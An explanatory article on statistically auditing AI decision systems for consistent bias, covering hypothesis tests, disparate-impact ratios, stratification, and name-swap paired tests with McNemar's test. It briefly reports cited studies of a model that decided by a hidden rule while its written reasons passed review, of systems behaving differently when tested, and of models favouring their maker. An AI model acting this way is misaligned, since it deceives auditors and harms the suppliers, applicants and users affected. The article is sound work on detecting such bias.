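# Statistical auditing of AI decision patterns for consistent directional bias

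## Why checking decisions one at a time can miss a consistent bias

Statistical auditing of AI decisions looks for bias across many decisions, where it may show even if no single decision looks wrong. When an AI system awards contracts or screens loan applications, each decision can have a sound justification while the system still favours one party more often than an impartial one would. A reviewer who reads the decisions one by one will approve them all. The favouritism is visible only in the totals, so auditors need methods that analyse totals. The basic method is to calculate how often chance alone would produce a result as lopsided as the one they see. Statisticians developed such methods long before AI systems existed, and the logic is easiest to follow in an example that doesn't involve a computer.

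### The Essex County ballot drawings

Nicholas Caputo, a Democrat, was the clerk of Essex County, New Jersey, from 1961 to 1991. The clerk drew lots for the top line of the ballot, which both parties believed won votes. State law required the clerk to write the party names on slips of paper, put the slips in identical capsules, place the capsules in a covered box, and draw one by hand. By August 1984, the county had held 41 of these drawings during Caputo's tenure, and the Democrats had won 40.

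If every drawing was fair, the series is like 41 tosses of a fair coin, so all 2^41 possible sequences are equally probable. In one of them the Democrats win every drawing, and in 41 the Republicans win exactly once. The probability of 40 or more Democratic wins is therefore 42 divided by 2^41, or about 1 in 52 billion.

Republicans sued, and the case ended with the Supreme Court of New Jersey's ruling in *Mochary v. Caputo* (1985). The justices accepted the arithmetic, writing that "few persons of reason will accept the explanation of blind chance", but granted the plaintiffs almost nothing. They let the 1984 drawing stand because the election was over and nobody had produced evidence of fraud. They suggested safeguards for future drawings, such as assembling the capsules in full view of the witnesses, and trusted the clerk to adopt them. Justice Robert Clifford agreed with the result but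 wanted to make the safeguards compulsory. He blamed the system more than Caputo, who had not made all 41 drawings personally.

The defence argued that the plaintiffs had counted the wrong drawings. It wanted to start in 1968, when the law changed the equipment, and leave out three years in which deputies drew. That left 14 drawings, and the Democrats had won them all. Fair draws produce such a run once in 16,384 tries, so the narrower count is much weaker evidence, but luck is still a poor explanation. A better objection is that people noticed Essex because its record was odd. New Jersey has 21 counties, and a Republican streak would have attracted the same attention. But even if all 21 had held 41 drawings, allowing for every county and both parties multiplies the probability of a record like Essex's by at most 42, to about 1 in 1.2 billion.

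The case is useful for auditors because people had watched the drawing. One of the plaintiffs looked inside the box beforehand, another read the slips, and neither objected at the time. The trial court found that Caputo had followed the statute as far as the evidence showed. In *Ballot Draw Day* (Wildstein, 2026), one of those plaintiffs, who suspected a chilled capsule or a fingernail mark, writes four decades later, "I still don't know how he did it."

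The witnesses could learn very little from any single drawing. A Democrat wins half the time if the box is fair and every time if it is rigged for Democrats, so one Democratic win is only twice as probable under rigging as under luck. That is too weak to support a court case. Over forty drawings, though, each Democratic win multiplies the ratio by almost two, and the total reaches the billions. The one Republican win shows that the clerk didn't rig every drawing for Democrats, but it is only weak evidence against his having rigged nearly all of them.

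The county faced a similar dispute under a later clerk. In 2023 a Republican sued over 18 consecutive Democratic wins, which had a probability of 1 in 262,144 if the draws were fair. The court declined to stop the next drawing, which the Republican won. According to Gothamist's *It's hard to tell the 'county line' is gone* (2024), the plaintiff then stopped pursuing the case and the judge dismissed it, so fraud was again not proven.

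### Null hypothesis, p-value, false alarm rate and power

The argument against Caputo is a standard hypothesis test, and the National Academies' *Reference Manual on Scientific Evidence* (2025), a guide for American judges, defines the terms. The null hypothesis is the innocent explanation that the statistician tests, which in Essex is that every drawing was independent and had even odds. The p-value is the probability, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as extreme as the observed one, so the calculation above counts 41 wins out of 41 as well as 40.

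The manual's example is the conspiracy trial of the paediatrician Benjamin Spock. The jury came from a panel of 350 people, 102 of them women. If the clerk of the court had drawn the panel at random from a population that was half female, the probability of a gap at least that large in either direction (the p-value) would have been about 4 in a quadrillion. With 155 women on the panel, it would have been about 4 percent, or roughly one panel in 25.

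Before seeing the data, auditors should decide how small a p-value must be to trigger action. That threshold limits the false alarm rate, which is the probability that a test flags a system that has no bias. Power also matters. It is the probability that the test flags a bias of a stated size when that bias is present.

Suppose a suspicious Republican resolves to object if the Democrats win all of the next five drawings. An honest clerk will set off this rule once in 32 times, a false alarm rate of about 3 percent. Now suppose that the clerk really does cheat, but with restraint, so that the Democrats win three drawings out of four. The rule catches this clerk only 24 percent of the time. If the Republican waits for 41 drawings and objects at 27 or more Democratic wins, the false alarm rate is still about 3 percent, while the power rises to 93 percent. The clerk cheats exactly as much in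 both versions. (How many decisions an auditor needs depends heavily on the size of the bias, and small biases are expensive to find.)

A low-power test that finds nothing is therefore only weak evidence that there is no bias. The National Academies recommend describing such a result as inconclusive rather than negative. An auditor who checked five drawings and reported no evidence of bias would be making a true but misleading statement.

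The most common mistake with p-values is to think that a p-value of 5 percent means there is a 5 percent chance that luck is the explanation. Several American courts have written as if it did. If an auditor tests 1,000 AI systems, 10 of which are biased, using a test with a 5 percent false alarm rate and 80 percent power, the auditor will flag about 8 of the biased systems and about 50 of the 990 unbiased ones. Roughly six out of every seven flagged systems will be unbiased. The chance that a flagged system is biased depends on how common the bias was before testing, which the p-value does not measure. In Essex the distinction hardly matters, because even someone who started out believing that only one county in a million has a crooked draw would have to give up on luck after seeing those 41 results.

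### What counts as a directional bias

A directional bias is a tendency, across many decisions, to favour outcomes that serve one aim or party more often than the baseline. The baseline is the pattern of decisions expected from a system without the bias. In the ballot drawings, Democrats would come first about half the time. The aim is the outcome or interest that the pattern serves, whether or not anyone intended it, and the beneficiary is the party that gains. Inferring intent from the pattern requires further evidence, as the New Jersey justices found.

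Many bad decisions have no consistent direction. A system that misreads one supplier quotation in fifty will make poor awards, but if the misreadings hurt every supplier equally, they are random error. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) separates bias from variance by running an AI model on the same question at least 30 times. Bias is the part of the error that goes the same wrong way on every run, and variance is the part that changes from run to run. Across the models and tasks measured, the share of error due to variance grew as the models reasoned for longer. An auditor who finds many mistakes in long, complicated cases should therefore not assume that they share a direction, since most of them may be random.

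Measuring bias this way requires a correct answer, and many of the decisions that matter here do not have one. If a buyer could reasonably choose either of two suppliers, neither choice is an error, so a system that always picks the same one has an error rate of zero but may still have a strong directional bias. This is why the definition refers to a baseline rather than a right answer.

Inconsistency is also different from bias. A system is inconsistent if it gives different answers to the same case on different days. It can do this without favoring either answer, like a fair coin, or while favoring one, like a coin that lands heads 60 percent of the time. If the system is biased, an auditor who reruns a single file and gets a different answer would wrongly take that as evidence against bias.

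Statistical auditing is for biases that no single decision reveals. It isn't needed when a purchasing system pays one supplier double the price of an identical rival bid, because a reviewer can see the problem in that purchase's file and ask somebody to explain it.

### The purchasing assistant

Suppose a company has used an AI purchasing assistant to make 10,000 awards, each to one of two suppliers, A and B. The suppliers are about equally good overall, and the company expects each to win half. In 9,000 cases one bid is plainly better and the assistant picks it, which gives each supplier 4,500 awards. The other 1,000 are close calls, where two or more choices are defensible. A choice is defensible if a competent reviewer who saw only that case would accept it. An impartial assistant should give supplier A about 500 of the close calls, but this one gives it 600.

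Every award comes with a sound written reason. In one file, supplier A costs 2 percent more but delivers three days sooner, and the assistant cites the delivery date. In the next, A is slower but cheaper, and the assistant cites the price. A purchasing manager could easily have written either reason. The company has never set how many days of delay are worth a 2 percent saving, so close calls depend on how the assistant weighs price against speed. Giving slightly more weight to whichever factor favors A is enough to shift 100 awards.

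Suppose the assistant had instead taken those 100 awards from the clear cases, giving A contracts that B plainly deserved. The archive would then hold 100 files in which the worse bid won, and a reviewer who pulled 300 files at random would have a 95 percent chance of finding at least one. When the bias is confined to close calls, no file contains a plainly wrong award. The same 300 files would include about 30 close calls, of which A would win about 18 instead of 15, and an even-handed assistant gives A 18 or more out of 30 nearly one time in five. A reviewer who read all 10,000 files but judged each one separately would approve every decision, and no one could say which 100 of A's 600 wins were the surplus ones.

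Good written reasons offer little protection against a consistent bias. Ashuach, Gekhman and colleagues (2026) report in *Can Latent Reasoning Drive LLM Outputs Without a Trace?* that a model they trained decided borderline loan applications by a hidden rule while its written reasons passed review. Data analysis has a similar weakness. In *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026), AI analysts with opposing personas drew opposing conclusions from the same data, even though their analyses had passed a check for major errors.

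Counting the close calls together, however, reveals the bias. If each were an independent even chance, A would win 600 or more out of 1,000 about once in 7 billion tries. The auditor has to count these cases separately, because the full record shows the bias much less clearly. A has 5,100 wins out of 10,000 overall, and if the auditor treats every award as a coin toss, the p-value is 2.3 percent. That might justify a second look, but hardly an accusation. The 9,000 clear cases dilute the bias because the bids decide them, leaving the assistant no room to favour anyone.

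An audit needs to report the size of a difference alongside its p-value, since with enough data even a trivial difference becomes statistically significant. The National Academies use the example of a firm that hires 52 percent of its male applicants and 49 percent of its female applicants. With a large enough sample, the p-value would be very small, but the gap would still be minor. The purchasing assistant's lean is 10 percentage points in the close calls and 1 point overall. Whether that is a large bias depends on how much the 100 contracts involved are worth to supplier B.

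The figure of 1 in 7 billion also depends on two assumptions that the company would have to defend. The first is that the close calls were independent. If a warehouse fire at B decided 80 of them in the same month, those 80 are closer to one event than to 80, and the calculation exaggerates the evidence. The second is that an impartial assistant would choose each supplier half the time. In Essex the law required an even chance, so nobody could dispute that baseline. But no law requires two suppliers to split the close calls equally, and if A's bids in those cases were slightly better on average, an impartial assistant might also have chosen A 600 times.

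## Comparing outcome rates in the record of decisions

An auditor needs a basis for comparison to judge whether 600 wins in 1,000 close calls are too many for supplier A. If the auditor has only the record of past decisions, a good starting point is the method American employment law uses to look for discrimination in hiring, which compares the rates at which a procedure selects people from different groups. In legal terms, a neutral-looking procedure has a disparate impact if it excludes one group disproportionately, whatever the employer intended. The method uses only results, so it suits software as well as people.

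### The steps of a disparate-impact test

The auditor chooses the groups to compare, such as Black and White applicants for the same job, and calculates each group's selection rate, which is the number selected divided by the number who applied. A group's impact ratio is its selection rate divided by the highest selection rate of any group. Under the four-fifths rule, a ratio below 0.8 generally counts as evidence of adverse impact, according to National Law Review's *EEOC Sends OIRA Final Rule Rescinding Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures*. The rule is part of the Uniform Guidelines, which the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) and other federal agencies adopted in 1978.

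The impact ratio takes no account of luck, so the auditor also tests the gap for significance. The usual test divides the difference between the two selection rates by its standard error, which is the typical size of the difference that chance alone would produce:

z = (s₁ − s₂) / √( p(1 − p)(1/n₁ + 1/n₂) )

Here s₁ and s₂ are the selection rates, n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of applicants, and p is the selection rate for both groups combined. If the procedure treats the groups alike, z will be above 1.96 or below −1.96 only about 5 percent of the time.

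The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023) gives hypothetical hiring results that show why both calculations are necessary. A screening tool selects 412 of 797 White applicants (51.7 percent) and 170 of 390 Black applicants (43.6 percent). The impact ratio is 0.84, so the tool passes the four-fifths rule. But the gap has a z-score of 2.6, and chance would produce a gap that large less than 1 percent of the time. If the tool had selected Black applicants at the White rate, it would have selected about 32 more.

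In the same example, the tool selects 7 of 17 Native American women and 215 of 412 White men. The ratio of their selection rates is 0.79, which fails the four-fifths rule, but z is only 0.9. Selecting one more woman would have raised the ratio to 0.90. The rule therefore flags this gap on almost no evidence, even though it passes the other gap, for which the evidence is strong.

The problem is worse when samples are very small or very large. If an employer has 20 applicants from each of two groups and decides each application by a fair coin toss, one group's selection rate will be less than four-fifths of the other's about 46 percent of the time. Now suppose each group has 10,000 applicants, and the employer selects 50 percent of one and 42 percent of the other. The ratio of 0.84 passes the four-fifths rule, although 800 fewer people are selected from the second group and the gap is more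 than 11 standard errors. Holistic AI, a company that sells audit services, points out that the Uniform Guidelines themselves warn against relying on the rule in small samples.

Some auditors flag a gap only if it fails both tests. This removes most of the small-sample noise, but the gap behind the 800 lost places would still go unflagged. The 0.8 threshold is a convention, and an auditor looking for directional bias has no particular reason to adopt it. It makes more sense to decide in advance how large a bias would matter in the case at hand, then check that the record holds enough decisions to detect it.

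### Counting standard deviations in Castaneda v. Partida

Courts have often measured such gaps in standard deviations. In *Castaneda v. Partida* (1977), the U.S. Supreme Court considered how officials in Hidalgo County, Texas, chose people for grand jury service. Mexican-Americans made up 79.1 percent of the population, but 339 of the 870 people the officials summoned over 11 years. A random draw would have produced about 688.

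The standard deviation of a random draw is the square root of 870 × 0.791 × 0.209, or about 12 people. The shortfall of 349 was therefore about 29 standard deviations, and the Court put the probability of this happening by chance at less than 1 in 10^140. The Court added, in a footnote that later cases made famous, that a social scientist would start to doubt that a draw was random at "two or three standard deviations". Texas had to explain the disparity because of these figures and the wide discretion its procedure gave officials, but it offered almost no evidence.

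The Court compared one group's share of the selections with its known share of the population, whereas the hiring test compares two selection rates. The Court's method fits a contest between two suppliers better, as long as the auditor can justify the expected share.

### Local Law 144 and federal enforcement in 2026

New York City requires part of this method by law. Under Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated hiring or promotion tool unless an independent auditor has checked it for bias within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. The auditor must report selection rates and impact ratios by sex, by race or ethnicity, and by combinations of these, but may leave out the ratio for any category with less than 2 percent of the data. If the tool gives scores, the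 auditor calculates the share of each group that scores above the median.

New York City's audit law doesn't set a passing mark for audits. According to the NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection's *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023), the law requires no specific action in response to an audit, although other discrimination laws still apply. The city also sets no requirement for statistical significance, and it lets auditors combine data from several employers and different kinds of job.

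The median can also be the wrong cut-off. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) converted a language model's ratings of candidates into pass or fail at three cut-offs. White candidates passed more often than others at a cut-off of 4, less often at 5, and at almost the same rate at 3. An auditor should therefore use the cut-off that the employer applies.

Enforcement has been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the state comptroller called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 audit. That may be changing. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) reports that the city is enlarging the department and has given it 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help build cases.

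Federal agencies are retreating from disparate-impact enforcement. The EEOC announced in September 2025 that it would end disparate-impact investigations, according to a letter from House Education and Workforce Committee Democrats. In June 2026, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel concluded that the Uniform Guidelines rest on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. On October 16, the EEOC sent the White House a final rule that would withdraw the guidelines' interpretive parts, which it intends to take effect in January 2027. However, the disparate-impact provisions are in the Act itself, so private plaintiffs can still sue, and states including Illinois and New Jersey have written similar liability into their own rules, as the National Law Review notes.

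The federal retreat may affect auditors mainly by reducing the data available to them. The EEOC is also trying to abolish the annual workforce report from which Local Law 144 takes its race and sex categories. Duane Morris' *EEOC Moves To Finalize Elimination Of EEO-1 Reporting* (2026) says the rule to abolish the report went to the White House for review on November 9. If employers stop collecting demographic data about applicants, nobody will be able to calculate selection rates by group afterwards.

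### How pooling hid disparities at Pymetrics

New York allows an audit to combine different jobs, so a tool can look balanced overall while treating groups very differently in each job. Suppose a tool recommends 70 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of White applicants for warehouse jobs, but 30 percent of Black applicants and 50 percent of White applicants for finance jobs. If each group's applicants are split evenly between the two jobs, both groups have an overall rate of 50 percent.

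Bommasani, Bana and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring*, found a milder version of this in real data. They obtained 4,197,168 applications screened by the vendor Pymetrics, which 3.4 million people made to 1,746 positions at 156 employers between 2018 and 2022. Applicants play online games that measure traits such as processing speed and willingness to take risks. For each role, Pymetrics trains a model to distinguish the game results of at least 50 current employees from those of random people in its database. The model then gives each applicant a score between 0 and 1, and the researchers counted anyone below 0.5 as rejected.

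Pymetrics' researchers had earlier published pooled figures that raised no concern under the four-fifths rule, and the new study's pooled figures agreed. The new study then analyzed each position with at least 30 applicants who had reported their race. It flagged a position only if a group's impact ratio was below 0.8 and z was at least 1.96. Because testing hundreds of positions is bound to produce some false alarms, the study also applied a correction that limits the expected share of false findings among the flagged positions.

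| Group | Recommended overall | Overall impact ratio | Positions tested | Flagged before correction | Flagged after correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 52.5% | 0.90 | 772 | 136 | 82 |
| Asian | 53.3% | 0.91 | 883 | 75 | 47 |
| Hispanic | 56.8% | 0.97 | 748 | 46 | 6 |
| White | 58.3% | 1.00 | 877 | 17 | 4 |

The 82 positions flagged for Black applicants are 10.6 percent of those tested, but they received 26 percent of all applications from Black people. If every group's recommendation rate in the flagged positions had matched that of the most selected group, another 11,513 applications from Black people and 29,320 from Asian people would have gone forward.

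The test exaggerates disparities because it compares each group with whichever group did best in that position, and when a position has few applicants, that group may have done best by luck. But this should affect every group, and before correction the test flagged 17.6 percent of positions for Black applicants and only 1.9 percent for White applicants. Luck in choosing the comparison group can't easily explain a difference that large.

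About 60 percent of applicants in the study had no race on record, so the researchers expect that they undercounted the affected positions. They also had no measure of how well anyone would have done the job, so the results show unequal selection but not whether the employers could justify it. The study covered only one vendor, Pymetrics, whose method is unusual, so the rates may not apply to software that reads résumés.

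Bommasani and colleagues recommend that auditors test each position separately. Each position has less data than the whole record, so an auditor who does this will miss more of the small gaps. A sensible compromise is to test decisions separately where the system uses different models or criteria, and to pool them otherwise.

### Replacing the protected group with a suspected beneficiary

An auditor can use the same arithmetic to test whether a system favours a particular company. The suspected beneficiary takes the place of the most selected group, and the auditor should name it before looking at the results. For the purchasing assistant, the impact ratio is 0.96 over all awards (B's 49 percent divided by A's 51) but 0.67 in the close calls (40 divided by 60). Pooling close calls with the other awards therefore hides the bias, much as pooling positions did at Pymetrics.

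The significance test for hiring has to be changed here, however, because job applicants can all succeed or all fail, while every award to A is a loss for B, so the two win rates contain the same information. An auditor who puts win rates of 60 and 40 percent into the hiring formula, with 1,000 bids on each side, will get a z of 8.9, which is too high. The right calculation, from *Castaneda*, gives a standard deviation of 15.8 awards, so A's 600 wins are 6.3 standard deviations above the expected 500. If three suppliers had competed for some contracts, the auditor could start by expecting A to win a third of those.

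These comparisons require a record of who gained from each decision, including companies not named on the contract. For example, an award to a reseller of A's products also benefits A. The record must also contain the facts of each case as they stood when the assistant decided, including the prices, delivery dates and quality data for each bid. It must list the available options, including any bids the assistant discarded before the final comparison.

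Companies often keep only the winning bid, which can ruin the audit. Suppose the auditor knows that A won 600 of 1,000 awards but not who else was bidding. If A was the only bidder for 200 of them and won half of the other 800, there is no sign of favouritism. Early filtering can have the opposite effect and hide favouritism. If the assistant rules B out on a technicality before comparing prices, and the record omits B's bid, A will appear to have been the only bidder.

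### Adjusting for the facts of each case

Even if the record is complete, A may have made better offers. The simplest check is stratification, in which the auditor groups cases with similar facts and compares outcomes within each group. In the close calls, one supplier is typically faster and the other cheaper, so the auditor can group these cases by which supplier is faster. The table shows two ways A could have reached 600 wins.

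| | Assistant that prefers speed | Assistant that favours A |
|---|---|---|
| Close calls in which A is faster | 750 | 500 |
| A's wins in those cases | 525 (70%) | 300 (60%) |
| Close calls in which B is faster | 250 | 500 |
| B's wins in those cases | 175 (70%) | 200 (40%) |
| A's total wins | 600 | 600 |

The assistant that prefers speed picks the faster bid 70 percent of the time, whichever supplier makes it, and A wins more often because it is usually faster. The assistant that favours A picks the faster bid 60 percent of the time when it comes from A but only 40 percent when it comes from B. Speed seems to count for more when A offers it, which can't be seen from the totals alone.

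Stratification breaks down when there are many facts to consider. Five price bands, five delivery bands and four quality grades make 100 strata, with an average of ten close calls in each. Regression deals with this by estimating the effects of all the facts together. For a contest between two suppliers, the auditor can use a logistic regression:

log( P(A wins) / P(B wins) ) = b₀ + b₁ × (A's price advantage) + b₂ × (A's delivery advantage)

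If the two bids are identical, both advantages are zero and b₀ alone determines the odds. An impartial assistant has a b₀ of zero. A b₀ of 0.405 means odds of 1.5 to 1, so A would win 60 percent of contests between identical bids. The auditor divides the estimate of b₀ by its standard error to get another z and interprets it in the usual way.

The estimate depends on the form of the equation, which here assumes that each extra day of delay matters equally. If the assistant ignores delays of up to a week and almost never accepts longer ones, the equation will mispredict many cases, and some of the error may end up in b₀. It's worth checking whether comparisons within a few coarse strata give a similar result.

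The U.S. Supreme Court made a simple adjustment of this kind in *Castaneda*. Texas suggested that differences in education might explain the shortage of Mexican-American jurors, since jurors had to be literate. The Court recalculated using only residents aged 25 and over who had some schooling. The Mexican-American share of the population fell from 79 to 65 percent, still far above their 39 percent share of the people summoned, and the probability of such a gap by chance was below 1 in 10^50. But the Court preferred not to rely on this comparison. Nobody had tested its assumptions at trial, and Texas checked literacy only after people had arrived in court, so schooling should not have affected who received a summons. For every adjustment, an auditor should likewise check whether the system had a legitimate reason to use the adjusted factor at that stage.

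### Omitted variables and controls that carry the bias

An adjustment can only use facts that are in the record. Suppose A included a free warranty in 400 of the 1,000 close calls, and the company didn't record warranties. An impartial assistant that chose A in 75 percent of those cases and half of the rest would give A 300 + 300 = 600 wins, and the auditor would report a bias that didn't exist. If B had offered the warranties instead, the same assistant would have given A only 400 wins. An assistant that gave A 500 wins would then be favouring it by 100, but the record would show an even split.

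Auditors can never rule out every omitted variable, but they can calculate how often one would have to be present to explain the result. Suppose an unrecorded fact makes A win whenever it is present, and the assistant splits the remaining cases equally. To produce 600 wins, the fact must be present in at least 200 of the 1,000 close calls. A rarer fact, such as an emergency order that only A could fill, can't account for the whole surplus, so a company that offers this defence should be able to produce many examples. Auditors can test for bias more directly by rerunning the same bids with the supplier names exchanged, since the unrecorded facts in the file stay the same.

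Adjusting for more variables can hide the bias if some of them already contain it. Suppose the assistant gives each supplier a reliability score before choosing, and it scores A too generously. In a regression that adjusts for the score, A's win rate will look justified by its reliability. The auditor should replace the score with the facts behind it, such as the number of late deliveries. Even those facts can reflect the bias if the assistant has been giving A the easier contracts for years.

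In the extreme case of Pymetrics, each model's recommendation depended entirely on how the applicant had played the games. An auditor who compared Black and White applicants with identical game results would find no difference in how any model treated them. The same would be true of any model that used only those results, however much its recommendations favored one group. An auditor who adjusts for game results therefore assumes that the games are a fair basis for choosing employees, which is the point in question. Illinois lawmakers had a similar concern about zip codes, and their law on AI in employment forbids employers to use them as a proxy for protected groups, according to National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026).

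The assistant that prefers speed has the same problem in a less obvious form. It applies its preference equally to both suppliers, so adjusting for delivery time makes A's advantage disappear. But the preference gives A 100 extra awards, and the assistant might have acquired it because A is usually faster. The company never decided what a day's delay was worth, so auditors can't tell from the record whether the assistant gave speed too much weight. They should report the results with and without each disputed adjustment, and explain why someone might object to it. If the company sets a price for delay before the next round of awards, the dispute won't arise again.

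### Why equal success rates do not prove equal treatment

A company might try to avoid these arguments by looking at how its choices turned out. But even if 90 percent of the orders placed with each supplier arrive on time, the assistant may have held the two suppliers to different standards.

Suppose the assistant also accepts or refuses small quotations one at a time, and each has a known chance of on-time delivery. Supplier A submits 50 quotations with a 95 percent chance and 50 with an 85 percent chance, and the assistant accepts them all. Supplier B submits 100 with a 90 percent chance and 100 with an 85 percent chance, and the assistant accepts only the better 100. On average, 90 percent of the accepted orders from each supplier arrive on time. But the assistant refused 100 quotations from B that were as good as 50 it accepted from A.

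An impartial assistant that accepted every quotation with at least an 85 percent chance of on-time delivery would look worse on this measure. A's orders would still be on time 90 percent of the time, but B's rate would fall to 87.5 percent, and the company might conclude that the assistant was too lenient with B. The average is misleading because it includes orders that any standard would have allowed. Unequal treatment affects the borderline cases, so the auditor has to compare the weakest quotations accepted from A with the best ones refused from B.

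Refused quotations have no results to compare. For hiring, Sarah Bana, who co-wrote the Pymetrics study, recommends in HRD's *Your AI hiring tool passed its audit. That doesn't mean it's fair* that employers advance a small random sample of the candidates the software would reject and track how they perform. A purchasing department can do this cheaply when bids are close by giving a few contracts at random to the bidder the assistant turned down. But a few contracts won't settle much. Even with 50 from each supplier and an on-time rate of about 90 percent, chance alone would often produce a gap of 6 percentage points.

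## Rerunning the same case with one detail changed

If a company can still run its purchasing assistant, it can test for bias more directly than by analyzing the record of past decisions. An auditor swaps the two suppliers' names in the old files and runs the assistant again, so each bid keeps its price, delivery date and warranty but now belongs to the other supplier. This is a paired test, which runs the same case twice with one detail changed and compares the decisions.

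Of the two assistants that each gave A 600 of the 1,000 close calls, one preferred the faster option, which was usually A. After the exchange, B is usually faster, so A's wins fall to about 400. The other assistant favoured A itself, so A still wins about 600.

### Counting flips with McNemar's test

Suppose the auditor draws 200 of the close calls at random and runs each one with the original names and with the names exchanged.

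| | A wins with names exchanged | B wins with names exchanged |
|---|---|---|
| A wins with original names | 52 | 68 |
| B wins with original names | 68 | 12 |

In 136 files (68 + 68), the same bid won whichever name it carried. In the other 64, the assistant switched to the other bid when the names were swapped, choosing the bid labeled A both times in 52 files and the bid labeled B both times in 12.

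McNemar's test, which the psychologist Quinn McNemar published in 1947, ignores the files in which the decision held and checks whether the flips lean one way. If names make no difference, a flip is as likely to favour B as A, so 64 flips are like 64 tosses of a fair coin:

z = (52 − 12) / √(52 + 12) = 5

Chance would produce a split at least this uneven, in either direction, about once in 2 million tries. A bid in these files wins 60 percent of the time under A's name and 40 percent under B's, an effect of (52 − 12) / 200, or 20 percentage points.

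If an assistant decided close calls by tossing a coin, its decision would flip in about half the files, roughly 50 times towards each supplier. An auditor who sees A win under both arrangements of a single file has therefore learned very little.

Pairing also makes better use of the runs. If the auditor had spent the same 400 runs on 400 different close calls and counted A's wins, the expected z would have been 4. Differences in bid quality add noise to that count, but they cancel out when the same two bids compete twice. The number of pairs an audit needs depends partly on how often decisions flip.

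Language models often answer the same prompt differently, so it helps to run each version several times. But repeats aren't new cases, so if the auditor runs each version of 200 files ten times and enters the results into McNemar's test as 2,000 pairs, the test will overstate the evidence. It's safer to calculate one number per file, such as how much more often a bid wins under A's name than under B's, and then test whether the 200 numbers average zero.

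### The order of the options

The test gives misleading results if A always comes first. Suppose an assistant pays no attention to names but picks the first bid 60 percent of the time, and the company's software sorts bids alphabetically, so A comes first in both versions of every file. Out of 200 files, the assistant will pick A both times in about 72 and B both times in about 32. That gives a z of 3.9, which looks like favouritism towards A's name. The auditor can prevent this by randomising the order, or by running each version in both orders, which takes four runs per file.

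Many AI systems prefer options that appear early. *A Cue's Hidden Price* (2026) reports this preference in AI shopping agents. In *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, Rozado (2026) asked 20 language models to choose between pairs of candidates. When selection was good for the candidate, as in a promotion or a loan approval, most models tended to pick whoever came first.

Rozado mainly studied gender. Each pair of profiles described a man and a woman who also differed in ways relevant to the decision, and Rozado reran the same profiles with the gender labels swapped. Most models chose women slightly more often when selection was favourable, but the choices were close to even when it was unfavourable, as in a layoff or an eviction. In a similar experiment on ethnicity, most models showed no significant difference in favourable decisions. Pooling all the models revealed a significant but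 extremely small difference, which disappeared when Rozado removed the explicit ethnicity field.

The order effect was stronger than the slight gender effect, so a careless test of gender could easily have measured order instead. The format of the question can also affect the result. Rozado describes an earlier study in which models favoured résumés with female names when comparing two candidates, but came closer to parity when rating résumés one at a time. An auditor should therefore present cases in the same format as the live system.

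An order effect can also be a directional bias. If the live software sorts bids alphabetically, the assistant that favors first bids gives A 100 extra close calls, just as an assistant that favored A's name would. The auditor should run the files in the live order as well as in random order. The live-order run shows how much A gains in practice, and comparing the two runs shows how much of that gain the company could remove by shuffling the bids.

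### Why software is easier to retest than people

Social scientists have tested employers this way for decades, though it takes much more effort than testing an AI system. The best-known example is a 2004 study by Marianne Bertrand and Sendhil Mullainathan, which *AI Auditing and the Access Question* (Cen and Alur) cites as a precedent for AI audits. They answered real job advertisements with fictitious résumés. Résumés with White-sounding names received 50 percent more callbacks than identical ones with African-American-sounding names.

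A manager who saw the same résumé twice under two names would probably notice, so auditors can rarely get a human institution's decisions on both versions of a case. Testing a firm's whole hiring process would be harder still. Cen and Alur point out that the auditor would have to gather everyone involved in hiring and give them a stack of applications, and that these people could easily behave differently because they knew about the audit.

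An auditor can run software thousands of times, and each run can start without any memory of the last. This requires only black-box access, meaning the auditor can submit inputs and see outputs but can't inspect the code. Some systems behave differently when tested, so Cen and Alur overstate the case when they describe the results as guaranteed to match the system's behaviour in practice. The auditor also needs the model version and instructions that produced the original decisions, so a company should keep both.

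### Dearer recommendations for wealthier users

*Et Tu, Brute?* (Priyanshu, Vijay and colleagues, 2026) changed the user rather than the seller. The researchers, from Cisco and Carnegie Mellon University, ran 325,000 experiments on 13 models acting as personal agents. The agents recommended flights, health insurance and computer science PhD programmes, each from a fixed catalogue of 200 options.

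The researchers wrote 32 user profiles, all named Alex, by combining five attributes with two settings each: wealth, employment, health, recent life events and neighbourhood. Each wealthy Alex therefore matches another Alex in everything but wealth. The users made identical requests, such as "I have a meeting in Chicago", and the agent recommended five options.

The outcome here is a price, so the researchers used a sign-flip test, which extends McNemar's idea to numbers. It starts with the price difference between the twins in each pair. If wealth had no effect, each difference would be equally likely to be positive or negative. The test reverses the signs in every possible combination and counts how often the average difference is at least as large as the real one. For yes-or-no decisions, the test gives the same answer as an exact version of McNemar's test.

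Eight of the 13 models recommended more expensive options to wealthier users in every domain where they gave usable results. Claude Opus 4.8 had the largest gap. The flights it recommended to wealthy users cost $198 more on average, and the insurance cost $284 more a month.

The agents also ran with no information about the user. Compared with that baseline, flights cost an average of $85 more for wealthy users and $51 less for low-income users. Leaving out the detail helps show which group's results have shifted. In the purchasing test, the auditor could run A and then B against a bidder with an invented name to see whether the assistant favours A or penalises B.

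A wealthy traveller may want a more comfortable seat, so a more expensive recommendation isn't necessarily a bad one. Priyanshu and colleagues controlled for this by having users ask for the cheapest option. Gemini 2.5 Flash still recommended flights that averaged $336 for wealthy users and $128 for low-income users. The gaps for GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.8 shrank to $21 and $20. A numerical price limit brought the gap close to zero for most of the capable models, which suggests a company can reduce this kind of bias by giving precise instructions.

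### Changing which company a model belongs to

An AI system might also favour the company that made it. Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025), in *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, accidentally found a way to test this. On its public website, GPT-4o strongly associated its own name with positive words. The preference vanished when the researchers used the programming interface, where the model had no instructions stating its identity. The preference returned when they added one line saying that the model was ChatGPT, and switched to a rival when the line named that rival instead.

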